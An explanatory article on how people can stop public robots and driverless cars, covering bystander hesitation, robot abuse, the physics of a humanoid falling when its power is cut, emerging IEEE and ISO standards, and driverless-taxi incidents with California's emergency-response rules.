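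People hesitated longest after the businesslike session, although the researchers had expected the friendly conversation to cause the longest delays. Perhaps the sudden plea surprised people because the robot had behaved like a tool until then. This matters for delivery and cleaning robots, which are businesslike nearly all the time.

The 2018 experiment found an effect in the same direction as the 2007 one and is often treated as confirming it, but it isn't a close replication because the robot, the conversation and the instruction all differed. The 2007 participants were given an order, while those in 2018 had a free choice, so the 13 who left Nao running weren't disobeying anyone. Neither figure is an estimate of the share of the public that would spare a robot in general.

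Both experiments also differ from an emergency, most importantly because leaving the robot on harmed nobody. If a robot is crushing someone's hand, sympathy for the victim should easily outweigh sympathy for the machine, so the 30% figure (13 of 43) should not be used to predict how many bystanders would let it continue. The delay may still carry over, and a robot arm can strike several times in the few extra seconds that were unimportant at the end of a laboratory session.

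The danger is greatest when the robot's own messages discourage the rescuer. A delivery robot with a theft alarm might sound it, or announce that it is recording, just as a stranger reaches across it for the button. The stranger, already unsure about touching someone else's property, now has reason to think they are doing something wrong. A talking robot that asks people to stand back or let it finish its job would have a similar effect. Makers can avoid this cheaply by switching off such messages as soon as a person touches the stop control, or by having the robot explain how to stop it.

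### When people stop or attack a robot for no good reason

Although some people hesitate around a robot, others may mistreat it. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues (2016) studied a social robot in a Japanese shopping mall, where children insulted it, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes punched it. Over 13 days, they managed to interview 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously mistreated the robot. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed what they were doing, and about half believed that the robot could perceive their behaviour. Adults and older children rarely took part.

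The 23 interviews in 13 days average nearly two a day. This is a minimum because it excludes children who weren't interviewed. The figure also comes from a robot that invited conversation. A red button that stops the whole machine would surely interest the same children, though perhaps less after the first few presses, since a stopped robot doesn't do anything.

Adults interfere too, sometimes because they object to the robots. On the New York plaza, a man followed one of the barrels, pointed it out to pedestrians and kept asking who was responsible for it. When a pedestrian said they loved the robots, he pulled the barrel over and walked away. Bu and colleagues think he associated it with surveillance, a concern that also came up in their interviews. Other people covered the robots' cameras to see what would happen.

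Those barrels had 274 encounters with people in 10 hours. One toppling would be a rate of about 0.4%, but the researchers chose that clip as an illustration and didn't set out to count attacks. Even if it was the only toppling, one event in 274 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2%. A company that operates hundreds of robots could determine the rate from its own logs. There appears to be no published rate of needless presses on any public robot's stop button, or of thefts per thousand delivery-robot trips.

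A stop button on a delivery robot probably adds little to the risk of theft, as long as pressing it doesn't unlock the lid. Anyone can already halt most of these robots by standing in front of them, and a thief would still have to open the lid to get the food. The button makes more difference to pranks. A robot blocked by someone's foot can drive on once the person moves, but a latched emergency stop lasts until somebody resets it, and the nearest employee may be twenty minutes away.

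On an escalator, a needless stop can hurt people. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Escalator brochure* advises riders to hold the handrail in case of a sudden stop. For non-emergency halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop", which Perez says brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches, or about 1.5 metres. An escalator moving at a typical 0.5 metres per second would take about six seconds to slow evenly to a stop over that distance. Riders would hardly stumble, but the steps would drag a trapped coat another 1.5 metres. The emergency button therefore stops the escalator abruptly, which helps a trapped person but puts the other riders at risk of falling.

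False stops can also be accidental. In September 2025 an escalator at the United Nations stopped with President Trump and the First Lady on it, which prompted Michigan Public's *How escalator safety mechanisms work* (2025). The UN said a videographer walking ahead of them might have triggered a built-in safety device at the top. Operators already accept some false stops from such automatic devices because they prevent injuries, and the same reasoning applies to a button.

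A mistaken press is more disruptive on a railway, because trains share tracks and stopping one affects those behind it. Perez notes that drivers and controllers check the alarms that passengers raise. Even so, Japanese railways, which put emergency buttons on platforms and at level crossings, tell the public to press them without hesitating, probably because people do hesitate. Deciding whether to delay a whole line because of a stalled car at a level crossing is much harder than deciding whether to stop one robot on a pavement.

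### Hiding the button or punishing misuse

Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. After an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs, the Washington Post reported in March 1989. All the escalators that the inspector saw at Rhode Island Avenue in June 2026 had clear safety pictographs.

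The officials' fear was reasonable, and whether secrecy was worth it depends on numbers that they probably didn't have. Let h be the number of real emergencies in a given period, Δq the increase in the chance that somebody presses the button once it is conspicuous, and H the average harm that a press prevents. Let Δf be the number of additional false stops and C the average harm each one does. A conspicuous button is better if

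h × Δq × H > Δf × C.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet of delivery robots has one real emergency per 10,000 hours of operation. A conspicuous stop button raises the chance that someone presses it in that emergency from 0.2 to 0.6, but it also leads to 40 more false stops over the same period. That is 0.4 additional rescues, or one for every 100 additional false stops. If someone needs ten minutes to reset the robot after each false stop, each additional rescue comes with about 17 hours of delivery delays, which most people would accept to prevent a serious foot injury.

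The same ratio could be unacceptable on an escalator. If one false stop in 100 threw a rider down the steps and hurt them as badly as an entrapment would have, the conspicuous button would do as much harm as good. A slow robot on wheels carries no passengers, so its false stops should be far less dangerous, though the risk from a humanoid that falls over when its power goes off is closer to that of the escalator. The calculation is most sensitive to C, which a manufacturer can reduce by making the stop gentler.

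Transport for London leaves its escalator stop controls in public view. Its byelaws forbid anyone to stop an escalator except in an emergency, or to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", and a court can fine people who break these rules. The wording allows for honest mistakes, but a frightened passer-by may not realise that. A warning about fines beside a robot's stop button would put off people who already worry about touching it.

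A fine also works only if someone can identify the culprit. Perez points out that when everybody present can stop an escalator, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did. In two American cases from 1997, injured escalator riders asked the courts to infer from the accident itself that the store was at fault, and the courts refused.

Most public robots carry cameras and could save a few seconds of video whenever someone presses the stop. That would deter some pranks without hiding the button or limiting it to staff, and it would show whether there had been a real emergency. But it wouldn't deter young children, and 14 of the people interviewed on the New York plaza were already uneasy about the cameras on a trash barrel.

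## What happens when the power to a humanoid is cut?

A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, suits a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. The arm may sag slightly before its brakes close, but its base stays in place. On a two-legged robot in mid-stride, the same stop switches off the motors keeping it upright, and the robot could fall on anyone close enough to press a button on its body.

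### Why a humanoid needs power to stand

An object stays upright by itself if its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A four-wheeled delivery robot's centre of mass stays above the rectangle between its wheels, so the robot remains upright when somebody switches it off. A walking humanoid often has only one foot on the ground, and its centre of mass regularly moves outside the area under that foot. In effect, it keeps starting to fall and catching itself with the next step.

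A robot is dynamically stable if it must keep moving its joints or wheels under power to stay upright. ISO is drafting a safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. A humanoid torso on a broad, heavy wheeled base doesn't need power to stay upright, so cutting its power is much less risky, although its arms may still drop.

A humanoid needs power even to stand still. Its centre of mass is above its feet, but its motors have to hold its ankles, knees and hips in position, and these joints give way when the motors lose power. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, gives the average size of current humanoids as 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. Prather and Keller expect such a robot to "tumble or slump to the ground" after a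 catastrophic failure and trap whatever is underneath, possibly a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

### The first second of a fall

The simplest model of a toppling robot is a rigid inverted pendulum. All the mass sits at the top of a stiff, weightless rod that pivots at the ankle. If the mass is at height l, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and θ is the lean from the vertical, the lean accelerates at (g/l) sin θ. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, and a robot that starts at rest with a lean of θ₀ follows

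θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(l/g).

The function cosh starts at 1, rises slowly and then grows almost exponentially. The constant τ sets the pace of the fall.

Take an invented robot of 32 kilograms, slightly lighter than the Unitree G1, with its mass 0.7 metres up. Then τ is 0.27 seconds. If the robot is leaning by 2° when it loses power, the fall goes like this:

| Seconds after the power cut | Lean |
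|---|---|
| 0 | 2° |
| 0.25 | 3° |
| 0.5 | 7° |
| 0.75 | 17° |
| 1.0 | 42° |

For the first half-second, the robot looks almost upright. It leans past 45° after about one second and hits the floor roughly 0.2 seconds later. Someone who notices the fall half a second in has about 0.7 seconds to get out of the way, which is enough for an alert adult but not for a person kneeling beside a victim.

A walking robot falls sooner because it is already moving. At 0.5 metres per second, the same robot would tip to 45° in about half a second. That speed is the suggested maximum near people in China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The limit makes a collision gentler, but it doesn't prevent a fall after a power cut.

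The energy released in the fall is

E = mgl = 32 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 220 joules,

about as much as a 22-kilogram suitcase dropped from one metre. The study group's average humanoid, with its mass perhaps 0.9 metres up, would release about 580 joules. It would take slightly longer to fall, because τ increases with height.

If somebody's leg absorbed all 220 joules over 5 centimetres, the average force would be 4,400 newtons, ten times the collision limit for the thigh in the factory-robot standard. In practice the floor would absorb much of the energy. Prather and Keller also warn against treating such limits as general. Those limits apply to single robot arms and to contact that is part of a shared task, and nobody yet knows what the right limits are for a humanoid that hits a bystander.

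The model's most important simplification is that the robot stays rigid. A robot without power usually goes limp and folds at the knees and hips, so its mass lands closer to its feet and endangers a smaller area. It may also come down faster, since a free drop of half a metre takes only 0.3 seconds. Gearboxes that resist turning slow the collapse, and friction in the joints absorbs some of the energy. The model also ignores slipping feet, outstretched arms and any load the robot is carrying. A 23-kilogram box held one metre above the ground would add about 220 joules to the fall, as much energy as the robot contributes.

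### Taking one more step

If the robot is working properly, it can finish its step and come to rest on both feet. A stop signal can arrive at any moment, including when one foot is in the air, so the robot has to calculate a new stopping movement immediately. In 2005, the Japanese researcher Mitsuharu Morisawa and colleagues published an emergency stop algorithm for walking humanoids. Researchers at Osaka University presented another method in 2006.

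In the pendulum model, there is one spot where a robot can put its foot and come to rest without another step. Engineers call it the capture point, and Prather and Keller list it among the measures that future stability tests could use. Its distance ahead of the centre of mass is

x = vτ,

where v is the robot's speed. For the 32-kilogram robot, x is 13 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second and 40 centimetres at 1.5. While the leg is still swinging, the distance from the supporting foot to the capture point doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so a late step has to be much longer. If a bystander's foot or a shopping bag is in the way, the robot needs a different step and probably a second one.

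Suppose a robot is walking at 0.5 metres per second and each step takes 0.6 seconds. If the stop signal comes just as a foot leaves the ground, the robot finishes that step and brings the other foot alongside, which takes 1.2 seconds and moves it about 45 centimetres further. That distance matters little on an empty floor, but it matters a lot if the robot is already pushing someone against a wall.

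The Chinese standards require a humanoid to update its posture data at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels one centimetre in 20 milliseconds, so the computing delay adds little to the stopping distance. The figures Beijing Daily reports are for walking and handling objects, and none limits how long an emergency stop may take.

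A humanoid that stops by standing on both feet has only partly stopped, because its motors are still on. If they switch off, it collapses.

### Getting down before the power goes off

A robot that kneels, sits or crouches first can lose power without falling far. The recommended stop setting on Spot, a four-legged robot, lowers the robot before cutting power. If the 32-kilogram humanoid lowers its centre of mass from 0.7 to 0.35 metres, the energy a fall would release drops from 220 to 110 joules. Kneeling with its shins on the floor also gives it a much larger base of support.

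Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The robot's safety controller supports functions at performance level d, one grade above the minimum for an emergency stop, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

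The company's press release, carried by Business Wire, says more simply that the button halts all movement immediately. A walking robot can't halt immediately and also slow down gently, so "immediately" presumably refers to when the stop begins. The robot's final posture matters as much as gentle braking, because a humanoid that stops smoothly but is still standing will collapse when the power goes off, unless something holds its joints.

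Few competitors seem to have had even this much. At a trade show in 2025, Agility's product chief, Melonee Wise, complained that the industry lacked basic red-button stops and said there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning ones that can share a space with people without handling the same objects (Tech Briefs, 2025). Agility had an interest in promoting a feature it was selling, but Wise also counted the company's own robot among the unsafe ones.

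Agility presented Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). When its sensors detect people, the robot avoids them, stops or sits down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

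Kneeling when a person comes near is a protective stop, because the robot's own safety system triggers it. If a fault then occurs, the robot may already be low enough that a power cut does little harm. This approach suits a warehouse aisle where people appear only now and then. In a busy shop, a robot that knelt for every customer would spend most of the day kneeling, so it would need to use milder responses, such as standing still while people pass.

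Agility doesn't appear to have published how long the robot takes to kneel, how far away the person is when it starts or how often it fails to detect someone. As a rough estimate, if the robot needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and one second to kneel, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in that time. A 163-centimetre robot would have to detect them at about 3.7 metres to finish kneeling while they are still more than its own height away, and a blind corner often allows less distance than that.

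A promotional video can't settle this. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) points out that a polished demonstration shows how a robot behaves in ideal conditions, but not in the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. His main source, Erikk Cass, works for iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers and so benefits if robot makers decide they need more data. The criticism still applies to a clip in which one person walks round one corner.

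Digit 5 will also work with a handheld safety pendant from FORT Robotics, which lets a manager stop a robot without going near it. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, expects the robot to ship in 2027. Like other remote controls, the pendant is no use to a visitor who doesn't have it.

A controlled descent also needs electricity, which a failed main battery can't supply. A small reserve could be enough. If the motors drew 500 watts for two seconds, they would use 1,000 joules, about a fiftieth of the energy in a phone battery. A phone battery couldn't deliver that energy in two seconds, so the robot would need a capacitor or a special battery, and a way to check that the reserve is charged.

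### Locking the joints

Many robot arms have brakes that engage when the power fails. Braked, unpowered joints are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but Prather and Keller advise assuming that a humanoid is unstable when its joints lock.

Suppose the 32-kilogram robot is standing on both feet with its joints locked and its toes 10 centimetres in front of its centre of mass. It will topple forwards if somebody tips it past about 8°. That takes only 2.2 joules, the energy needed to lift a one-kilogram bag of flour 23 centimetres. A person squeezing past in a crowded restaurant could tip it that far by accident.

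If the brakes lock in mid-step, the robot may fall without being pushed. It then falls stiffly, like the pendulum in the calculation, and its head reaches as far from its feet as possible. Brakes can therefore make a fall worse by preventing the legs from folding. They are more useful on a robot that is already kneeling, or in an arm that would otherwise drop its load. Any brake that could hold a joint closed on someone's hand also needs a release that people can find.

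### Choosing where to fall

If the robot can't avoid falling, it may still be able to fall away from people. In 2009 Seung-kook Yun, Ambarish Goswami and Yoshiaki Sakagami described a method for this, and Goswami and colleagues later tested it on the small humanoid Nao. A toppling robot tips over one edge of its support polygon. It can take a quick step to move that edge and so change the direction of the fall. It can also move its limbs to redistribute its mass.

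The robot has about a second to detect the fall, find the people around it and place its foot, and less if it was already walking. In a queue or a lift, there may be no clear space to fall into. Nao is less than 60 centimetres tall, so a successful test on it doesn't show that a 66-kilogram robot could do the same beside a crowd.

Prather and Keller suggest preparing for the fall before the power is cut. They imagine a zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched according to the robot's speed. When somebody enters the zone, the robot puts both feet on the ground, keeps almost still and leans so that it would fall away from that person if it lost power. They offer this as an illustration, not a rule to adopt. For a robot 163 centimetres tall, the zone covers about 8 square metres even when the robot is standing still. A warehouse could provide that much space,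 but a restaurant would have to remove tables.

Their report also sketches a scale for classifying how robots respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The table lists their levels and adds a last column with the main difficulty for somebody standing close by.

| Level | What the robot does | Difficulty for a person nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything immediately | The robot falls |
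| 1 | Applies brakes | A locked robot can topple or keep someone trapped |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Its limbs may close on someone |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state | The sensors and software must still work |
| 3-1 | Does the same with reserve power after the main supply fails | The reserve must be charged |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure won't endanger people | In a crowd there may be no such movement |

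Higher-level stops protect people better when everything works, but they depend on more parts. A level 0 stop needs little more than a switch that opens. It is probably best for the robot to attempt a controlled stop and fall back on a simpler one if that fails.

Designers can also make the fall less harmful. Prather and Keller mention soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags and, in hazardous areas, overhead gantries. Nearly all the humanoids they surveyed have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic, and the only exceptions are made by 1X and Clone. Padding needs no sensors and works even if the robot's computer has crashed.

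### When standing still is also unsafe

On stairs, a humanoid may have no room to kneel, and one with locked joints can fall down the whole flight. For the 32-kilogram robot, a drop of 3 metres would add about 940 joules, more than four times the energy of a fall on level ground. It could hold a handrail or sit down on the step behind it, but both need working motors. Until a maker has tested these movements, it would be safer to keep the robot off stairs or to keep people off the steps below it.

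Better walking will reduce the number of falls. In September 2026, iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reported a new international standard that tests legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China led the standard's development, according to China.com.cn's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026). But doing well in a test of ordinary climbing doesn't prove that a robot can stop safely halfway up. Testing that would require someone to press the stop button at random points during the climb.

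A robot carrying a pan of hot oil is dangerous in almost any stopped position. If the arm goes limp, the oil spills, and if the robot kneels, the pan comes down to the height of a child's face. A gripper that stays closed without power keeps hold of the handle but doesn't keep the pan level. The robot would do best to hold the pan steady, move it to a nearby surface and lower itself to the ground, which could take several seconds. A restaurant can avoid the problem by having people carry the hot food.

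Makers also want humanoids to lift people, for instance to help an elderly person out of bed. Prather and Keller note that this is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. Cutting the power could drop the patient, while freezing could leave them hanging in the robot's arms. The obvious choice is to lower the patient slowly onto the bed, and hospital hoists usually have an emergency control for this. A humanoid would need a similar control that a nurse could work by hand.

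If the robot has pinned someone, its weight can keep pressing on them after the power is cut. A 66-kilogram robot weighs about 650 newtons. If only a third of that rested on the person's abdomen, the force would be about twice the factory limit for steady clamping there, which is 110 newtons. Limp joints help rescuers move an arm or leg aside, but they may also let the body settle more heavily. Kneeling could crush someone under the robot. The first movement should usually be away from the victim, but the robot may not be able to tell which way that is. Handles on its body would help two adults lift it off.

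Sometimes a fault makes a controlled stop impossible. If a knee motor fails while that leg carries the robot's weight, the other joints have very little time to compensate. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control that tolerates hardware failures and falls as one of the main trends in physical safety. But if a faulty sensor wrongly indicates that the robot is leaning, the robot may hit people as it tries to regain its balance. The Unitree G1 that bloodied a man's nose in China was thrashing its limbs after losing its balance.

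In such a case, cutting the power at once is better, especially if the robot is already on the ground. A separate safety circuit could give the robot a few seconds to kneel, then cut the power whether or not it had knelt. If the limit were three seconds and the robot struck once a second, a robot that failed to kneel would land about three more blows. A shorter limit would allow fewer blows, but some working robots would be only halfway down when the power went off.

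The person pressing the button can't make this choice, because they don't know whether a sensor has failed, and under ISO 13850 they shouldn't have to consider the effects of pressing it. Unless the robot has a two-level stop, its designer has to decide in advance what a single press does in each of these situations. A rule such as Japan's, which requires a delivery robot's motor to stop at once, removes the need to choose for a four-wheeled machine but would make a walking humanoid fall.

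### What the IEEE study group recommended

Prather and Keller published the study group's report in September 2025. Its main recommendation is to deal with stability first, because no published standard includes a way to measure how well a humanoid keeps its balance. The group wants ASTM and IEEE to develop the measurements and test methods, and ISO and IEC to turn them into minimum safety requirements. A joint working group would coordinate the four organizations' work.

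The proposed tests include pushing a standing robot, making it walk on uneven ground with a load and having it hand objects to a person. In another, testers knock the robot off balance, then measure the impact forces and record its final position. A stop test could use much of the same equipment.

Performance levels, the usual grades for safety circuits, don't suit these manoeuvres well, because whether a robot can kneel safely depends on its speed, its load, the floor and the person beside it. The group therefore prefers to measure how often the robot succeeds in defined situations, similar to the approach for driverless cars. Such rates take many trials to establish. Even 300 successful descents in a row would show only that fewer than about 1 in 100 fail, with 95% confidence. At that failure rate, a fleet whose buttons were pressed 1,000 times a year could still have up to ten falls a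 year.

The report recommends several kinds of stop, from immediately cutting power to a controlled return to a safe state. Both the robot and the people interacting with it should be able to trigger them. A button on the robot's body helps only if a person is physically able to reach it and can safely touch the robot at that moment, so the group suggests new, accessible kinds of remote emergency stop. This part of the report draws on 50 survey responses from specialists and laypeople, so it reflects informed opinion rather than tests of which controls work.

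The report is less clear about whether humanoids should be in public at all before the standards are ready. Its chapter on the market says humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people. The chapter on stability recommends gaining experience with humanoids near people "without entirely blocking the adoption of technology". These positions are compatible if the experience comes from workplaces with trained staff, but not if it comes from customers in a restaurant.

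### ISO 25785-1 and the places it leaves out

ISO 25785-1 will be the first international safety standard for robots that can fall over when they lose power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation. Further drafts and votes normally follow, so its requirements may still change.

Agility helped propose the standard, according to Automation World, and one of its employees was a project leader in the American delegation in 2025. The other two leaders were Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and Carole Franklin of the industry's trade association, according to Tech Briefs. Vicentini also co-wrote the study group's chapter on stability. Manufacturers know best how their robots fail, but none of the three leaders represents the public.

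Like the factory-robot standard, the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It covers a warehouse and might cover a restaurant's kitchen, but it would not cover the dining room in Cupertino, a shop floor, a hotel lobby or a pavement. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. A second part, on how to install these robots for particular jobs, is to follow.

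For other settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. Under the edition in force, designers need only minimise the danger of overturning or falling, and for stability it refers them to two wheelchair standards. Prather and Keller note that it doesn't deal with robots that balance themselves or change their footing as they move. Although ISO 13482 allows for the public, it therefore hardly deals with how a humanoid in a shop keeps its balance, and the draft that does deal with balance excludes the public.

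A manufacturer could voluntarily apply the industrial rules to a shop robot, and many would probably help. Prather and Keller accept that companies will borrow from existing standards for now, but warn against picking out individual requirements, because each depends on assumptions about where the robot works. For example, a stop that is safe when trained workers stand two metres back may not be safe when a child is holding the robot's hand.

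The technical report ISO 4448-1, which offers governments a framework for regulating mobile robots in public areas, explicitly includes legged robots. It introduces a "shy distance", the minimum distance a robot should try to keep from bystanders who are inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained. For a humanoid, this would have to be at least its height to keep people clear of a fall, and few pavements are wide enough for that.

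## How can passengers, police and firefighters stop a driverless car?

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic, making them the largest public test so far of how people stop a machine with no operator on board. The main American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. It runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In California alone, it was making more than a million passenger trips a month by September 2025, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

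The available controls depend on who wants the car to stop:

| Person | What they can use | Who or what carries out the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen; a call to support | The car's software, which picks the place |
| Police officer, firefighter or emergency dispatcher | A dedicated phone line; for people at the scene, a voice link in the car and any manual override | The company's remote staff, or the officer in the driver's seat |
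| Pedestrian | A call to 911 | The company, after a dispatcher has contacted it |

### The passenger's button

A Waymo passenger can end a ride early by tapping "Pull over" in the phone app. The option is also on the car's screen, according to Waymo's *In-car features*, but it is under the cabin preferences with temperature and legroom, where a frightened passenger might not think to look. Another version of the page describes a pull-over button on the passenger screen itself, which would be easier to find. Passengers can also call support from the screen or the app, and the app has a 911 button that also alerts support staff.

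The pull-over button requests a stop, but the car's system selects where to make it. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), hard braking at 6 m/s² would stop a car in about 2 seconds and 15 metres. If the nearest safe place is 150 metres ahead and the car brakes gently at 3 m/s², stopping there takes about 13 seconds. That is fine for a passenger who feels ill, but much too slow if the car is about to hit someone.

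Bystanders may not understand what a driverless car is doing. InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude’: L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo* describes a man who shook a Waymo because he thought the people in it couldn't get out. Waymo said that the riders had pressed the pull-over button, that the car had stopped beside a pavement, and that they could have left safely at any time.

In December 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to the airport in Phoenix, Arizona, when his Waymo began driving in circles around a car park. He reached a support agent by phone quickly enough, but the call didn't stop the car, and he filmed it circling as they talked. Nobody was hurt. Waymo later put the delay at just over five minutes and said a software update had fixed the problem.

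California requires driverless taxis to have a two-way link between passengers and remote staff, for use when a fault endangers people or keeps the car from working properly. Passengers can therefore talk to someone, but they can count on stopping the car only if the person who answers can halt it or immediately hand the call to somebody who can.

### Why the car looks for somewhere to stop

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules adopted by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a company to describe how its car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous system failure. If feasible, the car should first move a safe distance away from the traffic lanes.

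There are good reasons for a driverless car not to stop suddenly. According to a study cited by the California Assembly paper, 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That share doesn't show how many followed a sudden stop, since drivers also run into cars waiting at red lights. But federal regulators investigated Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, over hard braking that had led to several such collisions, and closed the case after a software recall.

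A stopped car can also do harm by blocking the road. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authorities complained to a state regulator about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for a few minutes to several hours. Many of these stops were on downtown streets, bus routes and cycle routes. In August 2023, Cruise's cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine. A button that only keeps a car still is little help to an ambulance crew stuck behind it, because they need the car to move.

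### The car that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres). According to the DMV's suspension order, it reached about 7 mph while dragging her.

If the car sped up and slowed down evenly, the dragging lasted about four seconds. Even a bystander who understood immediately could hardly have reached a button on the car in that time, let alone contacted a remote operator. Staying where it was after the first stop could have kept the car from harming the pedestrian further. Cruise's software had assessed the collision incorrectly and carried out the manoeuvre that suits most other failures. The following month, the company recalled 950 cars to change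 how they respond after a crash.

Even with a passenger on board, the pull-over button would have been the wrong control here, because pressing it would have started the same kind of movement that injured the pedestrian. A car therefore needs separate commands for getting out of the way and for staying exactly where it is. When it can't rule out that someone is underneath, it should stay put, even if it blocks a lane.

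The DMV took away Cruise's permits after accusing the company of misrepresenting the crash. According to the California Assembly paper, the DMV alleged that Cruise had paused its video before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors later closed the taxi service.

### What officers and fire crews can do at the scene

Fire crews in San Francisco had to improvise at first. In January 2023, a Cruise car drove towards hoses at an active fire, and firefighters couldn't stop it until they smashed one of its front windows, according to the transport authorities' complaint. They had noticed the hazard but had no control that worked on the car.

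Companies now publish guides to handling their driverless cars in an emergency. Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024), which covers its electric Jaguar cars, is for trained responders with a professional background in dealing with damaged vehicles. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) includes a free hotline, ways to keep the car from rolling away, instructions for disconnecting the 12-volt and high-voltage batteries, and the places where rescuers must not cut.

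An officer calls the hotline or uses the voice link in the car, and someone at the company identifies the car. The officer can then ask the company to hold the car still, move it, or let the officer drive it away. California also requires each company's guide to explain how to approach the car safely and how to tell whether it is still in autonomous mode. A stationary car looks the same whether it is off or about to pull away, so an officer needs to know this before kneeling in front of it.

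Few officers will remember all this without practice. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person, at over 150 agencies, but the United States has well over a million police officers and firefighters, and the training has to be repeated as staff and cars change. EMS1 reports that Waymo and a highway safety association have also launched a free online course, which covers shutting the car down. In Culver City, near Los Angeles, a 2024 police bulletin referred officers to a guidebook in the watch commander's office. That helps with training, but an officer at a crash needs the phone number on the car.

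Even trained officers can take a long time to move a driverless car. In August 2025, one became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, south of San Francisco. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Senator Dave Cortese's office published this account while promoting a bill on the subject, so it had a reason to pick a bad case. Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch investigation, reports at least six cases in which police or firefighters drove Waymos away themselves. One was during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and another was during a California wildfire evacuation, possibly for the Redwood City fire.

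In each of these cases, an officer had to drive the car while other people needed help. The manual controls at least worked. With a car that had no steering wheel or pedals, the officer would have had to wait for the company or a tow truck.

### California's thirty-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to give emergency responders faster access to their driverless cars. The table shows the main rules and their dates.

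| Date | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Lets police issue a notice to the company when its car breaks a traffic law |
| 28 April 2026 (adopted) | Lets the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or road types without suspending the whole permit |
| 1 July 2026 | Sets time limits for answering responders and for ordering cars out of an area; gives police and firefighters access to manual overrides |
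| 1 July 2028 | Requires companies to send technicians to the scene and report response times; adds penalties |

The July 2026 law, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code in FindLaw's online copy, requires a phone line that a remote human operator answers within 30 seconds whenever the cars are on the road. Each car must also have a voice link that connects nearby responders to a remote operator within 30 seconds. That operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs or let the responder move it. If the car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.

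Responders can also order driverless cars out of an area, for example around a fire or a shooting. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The limit applies only to sending the instruction, so the last car may take longer to get out, and a car that is already stuck may not get out at all. The 30-second limits likewise apply only to how soon somebody answers and set no deadline for the car to stop.

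Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the voice-link and override requirements, although the DMV may write its own rules for them. This gap is significant now that California has opened its roads to driverless trucks, because a loaded truck takes longer to stop and does more damage than a taxi.

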